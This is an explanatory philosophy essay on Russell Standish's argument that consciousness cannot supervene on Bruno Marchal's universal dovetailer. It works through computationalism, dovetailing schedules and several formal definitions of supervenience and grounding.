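# Whether consciousness can supervene on a computation that does not change with the observer's state

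## What do supervenience, computationalism and the universal dovetailer mean?

Computationalism is the view that a mind is a computation, so running the right program is enough for consciousness. If it is true, a program that runs every other program gives rise to every possible experience through the same computation. Russell Standish (2018) concluded in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that consciousness cannot supervene on that computation, because experiences differ while the computation stays the same.

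The conclusion seems at odds with computationalism, the view the argument starts from. A computationalist expects consciousness to depend on computation if it depends on anything, and supervenience is roughly the weakest form of such dependence.

### Supervenience and its direction

A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) puts it. Its example is a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because nobody could change those without changing the molecules. The colours and shapes therefore supervene on the molecules. The price does not, because the copy would sell for much less at auction. Philosophers call the B side, here the molecules, the base or substrate.

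Two things that match in the base must therefore also match in whatever supervenes on it. A single pair of cases that match in the base but differ in what supervenes on it refutes a supervenience claim. The pair need only be possible, because the slogan contains "cannot" rather than "does not". Formal versions of supervenience differ on how strong this "cannot" is and on whether the claim compares individuals or whole worlds.

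If A supervenes on B, there can be no difference in A without a difference in B, but there can be a difference in B without one in A. B determines A in the way a function's argument determines its value. Many arguments may share a value, but each has only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a washing machine and a paper bag, which are very different physically but mentally alike, because neither has a mind.

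Donald Davidson popularized the term "supervenience" in the philosophy of mind in 1970. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, he explained it in terms of both difference and change. Two events cannot be alike physically but differ mentally, and an object cannot alter mentally without altering physically. The first condition applies to any two things, and the second to one thing at two times. Standish's own loose definition refers to change, while the slogan refers to difference. For most purposes the distinction doesn't matter, but a base that never changes is an exception.

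Supervenience allows for multiple realisability, the idea that one mental kind can occur in many physical kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea to Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 attacked the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems are very different. If pain were one brain state, all of these animals would have to share it, which Putnam thought almost certainly false. He also thought that robots and Martians without brains like ours could feel pain. Pain could still supervene on the physical, because supervenience only rules out a mental difference without a physical one, and here the physical states differ while the mental state is the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers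 have therefore held that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them.

Philosophers often modelled their arguments for multiple realisability on computers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a "copy" command, which has no single physical process common to every kind of hardware that can carry it out. Pain might likewise have no single physical process common to every kind of creature that can feel it.

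### Saying yes to the doctor

Computationalism goes further and, in its strong form, holds that a mind is itself a computation. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes this from weak computationalism, which holds only that any adequate science of cognition must use computational terms. A person can accept the weak form while denying that minds are computers. The strong form implies that an artificial system running the right program would have a mind. Standish's puzzle arises only for the strong form.

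Bruno Marchal, a researcher in Brussels whose work Standish builds on, often introduces the strong form of computationalism with a thought experiment. As Standish tells it, a patient has terminal brain cancer, and the doctor offers to replace the brain with a computer whose program starts from the brain's synaptic weights. If the patient doubts they would survive this, the doctor offers an emulation of every atom in the brain, and then a quantum-mechanical simulation of the particles that make up the atoms. Anyone who believes the patient would survive any of these replacements is a computationalist.

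Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, defines the "yes doctor" hypothesis as the assumption that there is a level of description at which a person given a functionally correct digital replacement would notice no change in experience. He calls this the substitution level. Because it could be the neuron or the atom, the hypothesis does not depend on any particular theory of the brain. Marchal argues that nobody can know which level it is, so a patient who says yes to the replacement is making a bet. The patient would lose the bet if the replacement walked and talked like them but was not conscious.

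Marchal's full definition of computationalism has two further clauses. One is Church's thesis, which implies that all universal digital machines can compute the same functions and, speed aside, simulate one another exactly. The other is arithmetical realism, the assumption that statements of arithmetic, including those about whether a given program ever stops, are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks and of whether a physical universe exists. Wei Dai, who discussed the work with Marchal, called this "a very specific kind of computationalism", a comment that appears in Marchal (2001), *Re: Marchal's CC&Q paper*. That seems fair, since many people would say yes to the doctor without having a view on whether numbers exist, and the basic puzzle about the dovetailer does not require one.

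### Same activity, same computation

Computational supervenience is the thesis that systems performing the same computation have the same conscious states. If running the right program is enough for a mind, then two computers running that program should have the same conscious states, however they are built. Physical supervenience is the thesis that systems with the same physical activity have the same conscious states, and Standish takes materialism to require it.

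Suppose an engineer rewrites a conscious program in another programming language. The machine now executes different instructions and its registers hold different contents, but it performs the same computation, so computational supervenience implies that the experience is the same. Physical supervenience leaves open whether the experience is the same, because the physical activity has changed. It is less obvious that the opposite case is possible, in which two machines have the same physical activity but perform different computations.

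Standish shows how it could happen with two programs that differ in only one instruction, where one combines the registers x and y with AND and the other with OR.

| x | y | x AND y | x OR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | true | true | true |

When registers x and y hold the same value, the AND program and the OR program give the same result and go through the same sequence of states. If the values differed, the sequences would diverge. Standish calls two programs counterfactually equivalent when they would match on every input, including inputs they never receive. The AND and OR programs are therefore not counterfactually equivalent, even if neither ever runs with unequal values.

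(The example idealises a little. A computer that keeps its program in memory stores one pattern of bits for AND and another for OR, so the match covers the registers and not quite the whole machine.)

On Standish's account, if computational supervenience is true, counterfactually equivalent programs have the same conscious experience. It implies nothing about programs that pass through the same states without being equivalent. Physical supervenience does imply that those programs have the same experience if their physical activity is the same. Marchal's movie graph argument, from which Standish's paper takes its title, uses this difference to argue that the two theses conflict. For the dovetailer, the difference means that a list of the states a machine went through does not determine which computation it performed, because the AND program and the OR program can produce the same list.

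### The universal dovetailer

The universal dovetailer is a program that runs every program. Standish credits it to Marchal's *Mechanism and Personal Identity*, which Marchal lists as a 1991 conference paper. The dovetailer is an ordinary program, short enough for a student to write. The only difficulty in designing it is that some programs never stop, so a machine that had to finish program 1 before starting program 2 might never get to program 2.

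No mechanical test can weed out all the programs that never stop before they are run. Marchal gives a diagonal argument for this, adapted here to one program on one input. Let P1, P2, P3 and so on be a list of all programs, and suppose a mechanical test could tell whether any given program stops on any given number. Let g(n) be Pn(n) + 1 if Pn stops on n, and 0 otherwise. The test would make g computable, so some program on the list, Pk, would compute it. Since g has a value for every number, Pk would stop on k, giving Pk(k) = g(k) = Pk(k) + 1. No number satisfies this equation, so the test cannot exist.

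The dovetailer solves this by interleaving the programs. It runs one primitive operation of one program, then one of the next, and keeps returning to each. What counts as a primitive operation depends on the language the programs use. *Re: Numbers, Machine and Father Ted* (Marchal, 2006), a message to a mailing list, describes it as one elementary Fortran instruction, such as an assignment or the reading of a register.

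A simple schedule does the job. In round n, the dovetailer runs one further step of each of programs 1 to n.

| Round | What runs, in order | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | program 1, step 1 | 1 |
| 2 | program 1, step 2; program 2, step 1 | 3 |
| 3 | program 1, step 3; program 2, step 2; program 3, step 1 | 6 |

Round n contains n steps, so the first n rounds take 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 steps. Step j of program k runs in round k + j − 1, and its place in the whole sequence is (k + j − 2)(k + j − 1)/2 + k. This number is always finite, so no program can block the others, and the dovetailer reaches every step of every program even though it never finishes.

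In this example, program 1 runs Alice and program 2 runs Bob. If computationalism is true, running program 1 is enough for Alice's conscious life, and running program 2 is enough for Bob's. Alice's steps fall at places 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on in the dovetailer's sequence, and Bob's fall at 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on. The steps that belong to one program form a thread. Alice's hundredth step is number 4,951 in the sequence, and Bob's hundredth is number 5,052. Putting their programs first is a major simplification. In a list ordered by length, any program rich enough to run a person would come extremely far down, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length.

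The toy version leaves out inputs. The full dovetailer runs every program on every input, which Marchal achieves by enumerating triples of numbers that specify the program, the input and the number of steps to run. The difference isn't essential, because a program with a fixed input is equivalent to a longer program that takes no input.

The exact schedule doesn't matter either. Marchal's message describes a zigzag up and down the list. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, uses dovetailing to compute all computable universes, and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. With that schedule, Alice would get half of all the steps and Bob a quarter, and the dovetailer would still run every step of every program.

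### Why it contains every experience

According to computationalism, for each experience a mind could have, running some program on some input is enough, and the dovetailer runs that program on that input. This leaves open whether a program counts as running when another program executes it one step at a time, with gaps. Between Alice's hundredth step and her hundred-and-first, for example, the dovetailer carries out 99 steps unrelated to her.

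One program can run another because, by Church's thesis, any universal machine can emulate any other exactly. Marchal addresses the gaps between a program's steps with a thought experiment about teleportation. A machine in Brussels scans and destroys a traveller, and a machine elsewhere rebuilds the traveller from the scan a year later. An outside observer's diary records the year, but the traveller's diary can't, because it went through the machine too. Alice is in the traveller's position for 99 steps at a time, because the state of program 1 doesn't record what the dovetailer does in between. Schmidhuber makes the same point about creatures in his computed universes, who "run on local time" and don't know how many instructions the machine executes for one of their moments.

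The diary shows that Alice could not notice the gaps. It would not persuade someone who doubts that Alice's program has any experience, but such a person has already said no to the doctor. A reader could also question the word "every", because the doctor asks one patient about one brain. The reader could say yes for human beings and still hold that some other possible minds are not computations. The dovetailer would then contain only the experiences of computable minds. This would hardly affect Standish's puzzle, which needs only two different experiences, such as Alice's and Bob's.

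### A run and a trace

A run of the dovetailer is a physical process that takes time and energy, and at each moment it has reached a particular step. Standish notes that today's computers can run only a short initial portion, and he doubts that our universe necessarily has the resources to run much more. But for his purposes, a universe is big enough if it can run the programs for all the experiences that humans could have in a lifetime.

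The trace, which Marchal writes as UD*, is the complete record of all the dovetailer's steps, taken as one object. The dovetailer takes no input, so the choice of programming language, program order and schedule determines exactly one trace. Standish imagines the dovetailer running on gears and cogs, or as pebbles that an infinitely patient child moves by the rules of the *Game of Life*, a simple grid-based system in which one can build a universal computer. If both carry out the same dovetailer program step for step, the two runs have the same trace even though they are physically very different.

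The dovetailer's trace is atemporal in the same sense as the decimal expansion of pi. A computer calculating pi holds different digits in its registers at different times and never finishes, but the expansion itself does not change. Its fifth digit comes before its sixth in order, not in time. The trace's entries are also ordered, and entry 4,951 is Alice's hundredth step whether or not a machine has reached it.

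The same list of states can come from an AND program or an OR program, so a bare record of states may leave out what makes a computation the one it is. The dovetailer's trace contains more than most records do. The dovetailer generates the text of each program before running it, so the trace includes the instructions as well as their results. The full version also runs every program on every input, so its trace includes what a program would have done on a different input, as another thread.

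Marchal holds that the trace exists without any machine running. Given arithmetical realism, the computations exist in arithmetic just as the digits of pi do, and he argues that inner experience belongs to these computations and not to any physical process that carries them out. This claim is much stronger than computationalism as most people understand it, and it rests on the movie graph argument. Someone who rejects the claim and insists on a machine that actually runs must still accept that Alice's thread and Bob's thread belong to the same computation, whose trace is the same whether we ask about her experience or his.

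## What is the argument, and which premises does it need?

Standish's argument about the dovetailer is three sentences long and comes at the end of a four-paragraph section on supervenience. That section is background for the main subject of his paper, Marchal's movie graph argument, which Marchal uses to show that computationalism and materialism are incompatible. Standish concludes that they conflict only if we live in a single universe too small to run enough of the dovetailer, and that they don't conflict in a multiverse. He doesn't mention the claim that consciousness cannot supervene on the dovetailer in his abstract or conclusion.

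The paper is a preprint. Standish put a draft on his blog in August 2014, in a post titled *Movie Graph Argument Revisted* [sic]. Members of the Everything List discussed the draft in March 2015. This mailing list attracts people who assume that everything happens, in some sense, and try to derive the observed world from that. Standish posted the preprint in August 2016, although its title page is now dated August 2018.

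The passage is only preparation, so Standish gives a definition of supervenience that he admits is loose, and he does not list his premises. He relies mostly on two analogies.

### The classroom and the party

Standish begins with speech. Saying "hello" moves air molecules differently from saying "hi", so speech supervenes on the motion of the molecules. He thinks people believe consciousness supervenes on the brain for a similar reason, which is that different experiences go with different brain states.

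He then imagines a class of schoolchildren that includes Alice and Bob. Alice's consciousness supervenes on the class, because it cannot change without a physical change in the classroom, mainly in her brain. But Standish denies that consciousness as such supervenes on the class, because Alice's, Bob's and the teacher's conscious states are all present in the room at once. If we turn from Alice's state to Bob's, the conscious state is different but the room is the same. Only the person whose consciousness we are talking about has changed. Standish calls this an indexical change, after words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where.

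The other analogy is to a party, where people can follow one voice among many. Alice says "hello" and Bob says "hi" at the same moment, and the word we hear depends on which of them we are listening to. The air moves the same way in either case. Standish concludes that the words we hear here supervene on the listener's state and not on the motion of the air.

This is true only of the word someone hears. Neither Alice nor Bob could have spoken different words without moving the air differently. A guest who hears "hello" and a guest who hears "hi" are also in different brain states, so the word heard does supervene on the air and the listener taken together. We can't enlarge the base this way in the classroom case, because everything physical about Alice and Bob is already in the room. The classroom is therefore the better analogy for the dovetailer, whose trace already contains every listener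 if computationalism is true.

In *The MGA revisited*, the thread about the draft, LizR (2015) asked whether the classroom example simply means that the class has no "group mind". Standish replied that this "would be one way of looking at it". It's a natural reading, but I doubt that the lack of a group mind is why supervenience fails, because the failure doesn't depend on whether there is one. If the class had a group mind, there would be one more conscious state besides Alice's and Bob's, and all of them would still have the same class as their base. If everyone but Alice were in a dreamless sleep, the class would presumably have no group mind, but there would be no second experience at that moment to compare with hers.

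LizR then asked how else one might look at it. Standish answered that his main point was that supervenience "is not what you think it is". He said some people take it to mean that consciousness needs a particular arrangement of its substrate. LizR had made this mistake earlier in the thread, by suggesting that supervenience rules out producing the same stream of consciousness from different physical states. Standish was right to correct it, but the correction doesn't explain the classroom, where one base goes with many experiences. Supervenience forbids that, although it allows one experience to have many possible bases.

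### The premises

With the missing steps filled in, Standish's three sentences amount to the following argument.

1. If consciousness supervenes on the dovetailer, every difference in experience requires a difference in the dovetailer.
2. The dovetailer contains every possible experience.
3. The dovetailer is the same whichever of these experiences we consider.
4. Some experiences differ from others.
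5. So, from 2, 3 and 4, there are differences in experience without a difference in the dovetailer.
6. So, from 1 and 5, consciousness does not supervene on the dovetailer.

The same argument can be stated with functions. Let D be the dovetailer, a Alice's experience and b Bob's. If experience supervened on the dovetailer, some function f would map each base to its experience. Then f(D) = a and f(D) = b, so a and b would be the same experience, which contradicts premise 4. The step most open to challenge is using D in both equations, since this treats the whole dovetailer as the base of both experiences.

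Premise 1 follows from what "supervenes" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the word this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example of a square, whose side length determines its area. The dovetailer determines the complete collection of experiences in the same way, but not which of them we are asking about. Premise 1 treats a difference between two members of the collection as a difference in what supervenes, and whether that is legitimate depends on which formal version of supervenience we use.

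Premise 2 depends on computationalism. Standish thinks the premise clearly follows, since the dovetailer runs every program and running the right program is enough for an experience. Bruce Kellett, another participant in LizR's thread, objected that Standish never defines a possible experience. The dovetailer runs a program in which Kellett becomes lighter than air and floats around the room, and others in which the laws of physics change from instant to instant. Kellett asked why we do not experience these things. Stathis Papaioannou suggested that nobody could form and sustain thoughts in a world with such changing laws, but Kellett replied that the changes would not need to be very frequent or large to cause trouble.

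This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain the orderly world we see with the dovetailer. According to another participant, Marchal admits that it is unsolved. But it doesn't affect the argument about supervenience, because floating around the room, if it is a possible experience, is one more that differs from the others. The number of experiences doesn't matter much either, since Standish's argument works with two. When a reader of *Movie Graph Argument Revisted* asked about the number, he said he believed that there are infinitely many possible human experiences, as many as there are whole numbers.

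Premise 3 does not depend on computationalism. The dovetailer has only one trace, which is the same whether we ask about Alice or Bob. Someone who thinks no computer could be conscious can accept this.

Premise 4 needs no theory at all, since having a toothache is not like listening to music.

The argument is valid without premise 2, but premise 2 makes its conclusion interesting. The decimal expansion of pi, like the dovetailer, is the same whether or not someone has a toothache, so consciousness doesn't supervene on pi. This isn't puzzling, because nobody thought experience depended on pi. But computationalism gives us a reason to expect experience to depend on the dovetailer, because it implies that running the dovetailer is enough to produce Alice's toothache.

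### One observer or two

Standish's loose definition is in terms of change, and a "change" in experience could mean that one observer has different experiences at two times, or that two observers have different experiences. His classroom example uses both meanings. He follows one pupil over time when he says that Alice's consciousness supervenes on the class, but he compares two people at the same time when he says that consciousness does not supervene on it.

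We naturally think of the observer over time because experiences have dates. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the examples of Sam, who had a toothache at 12:05, and Sheila, who spent five minutes wondering about Fermat's last theorem. He thinks the natural and almost inescapable explanation is that conscious events supervene on simultaneous physical events.

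The toy schedule from earlier, in which program 1 runs Alice and program 2 runs Bob, can show what difference the two meanings make. Suppose Alice has a toothache during rounds 101 to 200 and feels fine during rounds 201 to 300. Bob listens to music during rounds 101 to 200. (A real experience would take vastly more than a hundred steps of a program, but this doesn't affect the reasoning.)

Round n contains n steps, so rounds 101 to 200 occupy places 5,051 to 20,100 in the dovetailer's sequence. Of these 15,050 steps, 100 belong to Alice, 100 to Bob and 14,850 to other programs. Rounds 201 to 300 occupy places 20,101 to 45,150.

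| Comparison | Experiences | Rounds | Whole trace | Machine's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer at two times | Alice's toothache, then Alice feeling fine | 101–200, then 201–300 | Same | Different |
| Two observers | Alice's toothache and Bob's music | 101–200 for both | Same | Same |

If the base is the trace, both comparisons yield Standish's conclusion. The trace contains the steps for Alice's toothache and the steps for her feeling fine, and it doesn't change when the toothache stops. It is also the same object for Alice as for Bob.

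The results differ if the base is what a physical machine is doing at the time. By the time Alice's toothache stops, the machine has moved on to other steps, so the change in her experience comes with a change in the base, as supervenience requires. Following Alice over time therefore does not produce a counterexample. The machine would also have moved on if the toothache had continued, but supervenience allows the base to change while the experience stays the same.

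Comparing Alice with Bob still yields a counterexample. During rounds 101 to 200, the same 15,050 steps of activity accompany both her toothache and his music. Someone who holds that only a running machine can be conscious, and that a trace is just a list, can therefore avoid the one-observer version of the argument but not the two-observer version.

A running dovetailer is in this respect like the classroom, but with an enormous number of pupils. Alice's consciousness supervenes, in Standish's sense, on what happens there, but consciousness as such does not. The trace is a more extreme case than the classroom, because even Alice's own experience can change over time while the trace stays the same.

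### The limit on the conclusion

Standish says that consciousness cannot supervene on the dovetailer, but adds that, according to computationalism, it does supervene on some of the "non-dovetailing computations" that the dovetailer runs.

He has to exclude dovetailers because they are programs too. A dovetailer runs every program, so it will eventually start running other dovetailers and a copy of itself. Each of these also contains every experience, so the same argument applies to it. He presumably says "some" because many of the remaining programs, such as one that only adds numbers, have nothing to do with anyone's experience.

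Alice's own program passes both tests in the toy example. It carries out different steps during her toothache than when she feels fine, so her experience does not change without a change in the base. Bob's experience differs from hers, but so does his program. "Alice's program" is a simplification, because Standish holds that infinitely many programs produce the same history of conscious states up to a given moment and then diverge, so nobody can tell which program they are.

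A computationalist can respond in four ways. They can accept the argument but replace the dovetailer in premise 1 with one of its threads. They can reject step 5 by arguing that Alice and Bob differ only in which of them we mean. They can deny that premise 1 requires a base that changes in time. Or they can accept the conclusion and give up the assumption that every difference in experience needs a difference in physical activity.

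## Which kinds of supervenience does the argument rule out?

Standish's argument treats the whole dovetailer as the base of both Alice's experience and Bob's. The slogan "no A-difference without a B-difference" leaves open whether a supervenience claim has to do this, because it doesn't specify which things have the A-properties and which have the B-properties. More exact definitions do specify this, and the argument refutes supervenience on the dovetailer under only some of them.

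### Four definitions

Philosophers usually state these definitions in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. Let A(x, w) be the full list of A-properties that x has in world w, and B(x, w) the full list of its B-properties there. The sign ∀ means "for every", and → means "if … then".

Weak individual supervenience compares things within a single world. If two things in the same world match in their B-properties, they match in their A-properties:

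∀w, ∀x and y in w: B(x, w) = B(y, w) → A(x, w) = A(y, w)

Strong individual supervenience extends the comparison to things in different worlds:

∀w₁ and w₂, ∀x in w₁, ∀y in w₂: B(x, w₁) = B(y, w₂) → A(x, w₁) = A(y, w₂)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits this distinction to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, describes a case where only weak supervenience holds. If two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same propositions, then either both have asserted something true or neither has. But suppose Ann asserts only that it is raining, in a world where it is, and someone else asserts only the same thing in a world where it is not. Only Ann has asserted something true. Strong supervenience implies weak supervenience, because w₁ and w₂ may be the same world, so a counterexample to weak supervenience refutes both.

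Global supervenience compares whole worlds. If two worlds match in how B-properties are spread over them, they match in how A-properties are:

∀w₁ and w₂: B(w₁) = B(w₂) → A(w₁) = A(w₂)

Global supervenience suits properties that depend on a thing's surroundings. Karen Bennett's *Supervenience* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a dollar bill. A counterfeit can match a real bill ink mark for ink mark and still not be a dollar, because being a dollar also depends on who printed the bill and where.

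Definitions of individual supervenience assume that the same thing has both the A-properties and the B-properties, as Kim points out at the start of *Supervenience for multiple domains* (1993). For example, if St Francis is a good person, then anyone with all his naturalistic properties must be good too, and St Francis has both the goodness and the naturalistic properties. A clay statue is a harder case for people who think the statue and the lump of clay are two things, because they will want to claim that the statue's shape supervenes on the lump's shape.

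Kim's solution was to add a relation R between the bearers of A and the bearers of B. Let R|x be the things to which x stands in that relation. In its strong form, supervenience for multiple domains is then:

∀w₁ and w₂, ∀x and y: B(R|x, w₁) = B(R|y, w₂) → A(x, w₁) = A(y, w₂)

Here x and y range over the bearers of A. For statues, R is "consists of", and the formula means that two statues can't differ in shape unless the lumps they consist of do. The weak form also requires w₁ and w₂ to be the same world. If R is identity, the definition becomes individual supervenience.

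### The dovetailer as the bearer

In the toy schedule, program 1 runs Alice and program 2 runs Bob. During rounds 101 to 200, Alice has a toothache and Bob listens to music.

Suppose the bearers are machines, the base is a machine's trace, and the A-properties are "contains Alice's toothache" and "contains Bob's music". The dovetailer has both properties. A counterexample to supervenience would need two machines with the same trace, only one of which contained the toothache. Standish's gears and pebbles can share a trace, but if computationalism is true, both contain the toothache and the music. A machine that runs only program 2 contains no toothache, but its trace is different, so it isn't a counterexample either.

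The argument needed both f(D) = a and f(D) = b, which is impossible if a and b differ. If the dovetailer is the bearer, f assigns the base D a single value, the collection {a, b, …}.

Standish uses this sense himself when he says that Alice's consciousness supervenes on the class. The class can't stop containing a pupil with a toothache unless something physical changes in the room. But the class can contain someone in pain without being in pain itself, and so can the dovetailer.

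### Observers as the bearers

When Standish denies that consciousness as such supervenes on the class, the bearers are the pupils. For the dovetailer, we can take the bearers to be observers, R to be "belongs to", and the base to be the intrinsic nature of the whole an observer belongs to. Intrinsic nature means what the whole is like in itself, regardless of which observer we are asking about.

R|Alice and R|Bob are then both the dovetailer, so Alice and Bob have the same base. Alice has a toothache and Bob doesn't, so the formula is false and Standish's argument is sound. Even the weak form of supervenience fails, because both observers are in the same world. It also fails if "cannot" means "cannot under the laws of nature", since any world that contains both of them contains a counterexample.

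The problem is that the result holds equally for anything else that contains two people. Alice and Bob might both live on Earth, and so in the same galaxy and universe, but have different experiences. In this sense, consciousness doesn't supervene on the physical universe either. A materialist can accept this, because materialists never meant that everyone in the same universe feels the same.

The claim deserves attention even if nobody holds it. If Alice and Bob both count as performing the dovetailer's computation, computational supervenience implies that they have the same experience. So a computationalist has to say which computation is Alice's, and it can't be the dovetailer's whole computation.

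There is a looser definition that the dovetailer does satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it coincidence-friendly supervenience and attributes it to Dean Zimmerman. Kim's definition requires that everything related to one base match everything related to a matching base. Zimmerman's requires only that it match something:

if B(x, w₁) = B(y, w₂), then for every x* related to x in w₁ there is some y* related to y in w₂ with A(x*, w₁) = A(y*, w₂)

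Let x and y both be the dovetailer. Someone in the dovetailer must then have a toothache that matches Alice's, and Alice herself does. The same goes for Bob. In effect, duplicating the dovetailer would duplicate all of its inhabitants.

Philosophers disagree about how much coincidence-friendly supervenience explains. A statue and its lump of clay have the same physical properties, yet only the lump would survive being squashed into a ball. Coincidence-friendly supervenience guarantees that any duplicate of the clay comes with one thing that would survive and one that wouldn't, but it doesn't explain why the lump is the one that would. Likewise, it guarantees a toothache somewhere in the dovetailer but doesn't explain why the toothache is Alice's.

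The missing piece is a relation that ties each observer to something of their own. Bader, in *Multiple-domain supervenience for non-classical mereologies*, calls this a co-ordination relation, and he handles a similar failure by adding detail to the base. One of his cases is like the difference between Alice teaching Bob and Bob teaching Alice. Both states of affairs have the same constituents, so the constituents alone don't determine which one we have. Once the base includes the order of the constituents, it differs between the two states of affairs as well. For the dovetailer, the corresponding detail is which steps run which observer.

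### Threads as the bearers

If each observer's base is the thread that runs their program, and the B-properties are the thread's own steps, then R|Alice is thread 1 and R|Bob is thread 2. During rounds 101 to 200, each thread has a hundred steps, and the two programs' steps differ. The difference in experience therefore comes with a difference in the base, as supervenience requires.

A counterexample would need two threads that match step for step but come with different experiences. The dovetailer contains many matching threads, because it runs other dovetailers, each of which runs Alice's program again. But if computationalism is true, every copy of her thread comes with the same toothache. Claiming that one of the copies is unconscious would provide a counterexample, but it would also mean giving up computationalism.

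This shows only that Standish's pair doesn't refute the claim about threads. Standish himself accepts the claim for some of the threads that don't run further dovetailers.

Strictly, R|Alice is an infinite set of threads, because Standish counts every computation that shares her history up to now as part of her. Kim's definition allows this, because R|x can have any number of members. Two such sets match if their members can be paired off so that the two in each pair have the same properties. Alice's set and Bob's set still don't match. Picking out a thread from the trace is a separate difficulty.

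The same distinction explains how consciousness can supervene on Alice, and separately on Bob, but not on their class, which puzzled LizR. Alice and Bob have different bases if each pupil's base is their own brain, but share one if the base is the whole class.

### Worlds as the bearers

Global supervenience compares complete worlds. Let T(w) be the dovetailer's trace in world w, and E(w) the total of all experiences in w. The claim is:

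∀w₁ and w₂: T(w₁) = T(w₂) → E(w₁) = E(w₂)

If the trace is a mathematical object like the expansion of pi, it is the same in every possible world. T(w₁) = T(w₂) then holds for any two worlds, so the total of experiences supervenes on the trace exactly when E(w₁) = E(w₂) for any two worlds, that is, when the total is also the same in every possible world. Marchal's view that arithmetic by itself accounts for all experience seems to imply this. Alice and Bob are not a counterexample, because the total includes the experiences of both.

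The claim has more content if experience requires a machine that actually runs, because worlds differ in whether they contain one. If the same dovetailer runs equally far in two worlds, they contain the same dovetailer experiences. The worlds could still differ in the experiences of creatures outside the machine, so the claim would need to exclude those creatures.

The total leaves out who has which experience. To include this, philosophers map the inhabitants of one world to those of another. Strong global supervenience requires every mapping that preserves B-properties to preserve A-properties too. An intermediate version requires only that, if some mapping preserves B-properties, at least one mapping preserves both. The weak version allows one mapping to preserve the B-properties and a different one to preserve the A-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the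 weak version allows Taylor Swift and the philosopher Peter Singer to swap mental lives with no physical change.

Suppose an observer's only B-property is belonging to a dovetailer with a certain trace. A mapping that swaps Alice and Bob preserves this property but doesn't preserve who has the toothache, so strong global supervenience fails. The weak and intermediate versions hold within this world, because mapping everyone to themselves preserves every property. The swap is Standish's argument in another form. Bader makes the general complaint using a dualist example in which souls trade properties while the bodies stay the same. He thinks a relation compatible with such a trade is too weak to count as determination.

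| Bearer of the A-properties | Base | What happens with Alice and Bob | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dovetailer | Its trace | It contains both experiences | No violation |
| Observers | The intrinsic nature of the whole they belong to | Same base, different experiences | Supervenience fails, even in the weak form |
| Threads, or observers by way of their threads | The thread's own steps | Different bases, different experiences | No violation shown |
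| Possible worlds | The trace, the same in every world | Every world's total includes both | Holds trivially, if the trace fixes all experiences |

### Supervenience on the cheap

The global claim is trivial because anything that can't vary supervenes on everything. If there can be no A-difference at all, there can be none without a B-difference, whatever B is. In Bennett's example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as supervenience "on the cheap".

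If the total of experiences is the same in every world, it supervenes on the dovetailer's trace, but also on pi and on Sara's T-shirt. Conversely, anything that supervenes on the trace must be the same in every world, because the trace is. The global claim therefore can't express the idea that experience depends on the dovetailer in particular.

The claim is less empty when the whole dovetailer is the bearer, since machines can have different traces, but it then has a weakness that Kim pointed out, in another version, for global supervenience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example. If a world were just like ours except for one extra ammonia molecule in a ring of Saturn, it would differ physically from ours, so global supervenience would permit it to contain no minds.

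Almost all of the dovetailer's steps belong to neither Alice nor Bob. If a programmer swapped programs 3 and 4 in the list, the trace would be different, and supervenience on the whole trace would no longer guarantee Alice's toothache, because its base includes the irrelevant steps along with the relevant ones. Computationalism would still guarantee the toothache, because Alice's program, program 1, would run exactly as before.

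### Grounding

One reply is that supervenience was never the right way to state the dependence. Bennett reports that philosophers today are more likely to appeal to grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. The truths of arithmetic supervene on Sara's T-shirt, but the T-shirt doesn't ground any of them. Grounding is widely thought to run in only one direction, whereas a circle's area and its radius supervene on each other.

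A computationalist could therefore say that Alice has a toothache in virtue of what the dovetailer does, not in virtue of pi. Standish's argument doesn't refute this, because one fact can ground several others. For example, the fact that a ball is scarlet grounds both the fact that it is red and the fact that it is coloured. Similarly, the dovetailer's operation could ground both Alice's toothache and Bob's enjoyment of music.

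Grounding also allows a fact to have many sufficient grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one person's existence grounds the fact that something exists, although something would exist without that person. Similarly, if countless threads run Alice's program, each would be sufficient for her toothache, but no single thread would be necessary.

The objection is that this gives up a test that needs only a single pair of cases and that critics can apply before anyone has worked out the theory behind a claim. Hilary Putnam, for example, imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid called "water" there is not H₂O. A person on Earth and their double on the other planet are supposed to match internally but think about different liquids. If that is right, no theory that reduces the content of thoughts to brain activity can succeed, whatever its details.

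Claims about grounding have no such test. Suppose one computationalist thinks the whole trace grounds Alice's toothache, and another thinks only thread 1 does. The trace includes thread 1, so both expect the toothache wherever the trace occurs. They can describe every dovetailer the same way and still disagree about what grounds the toothache. Critics of grounding doubt that the notion adds anything.

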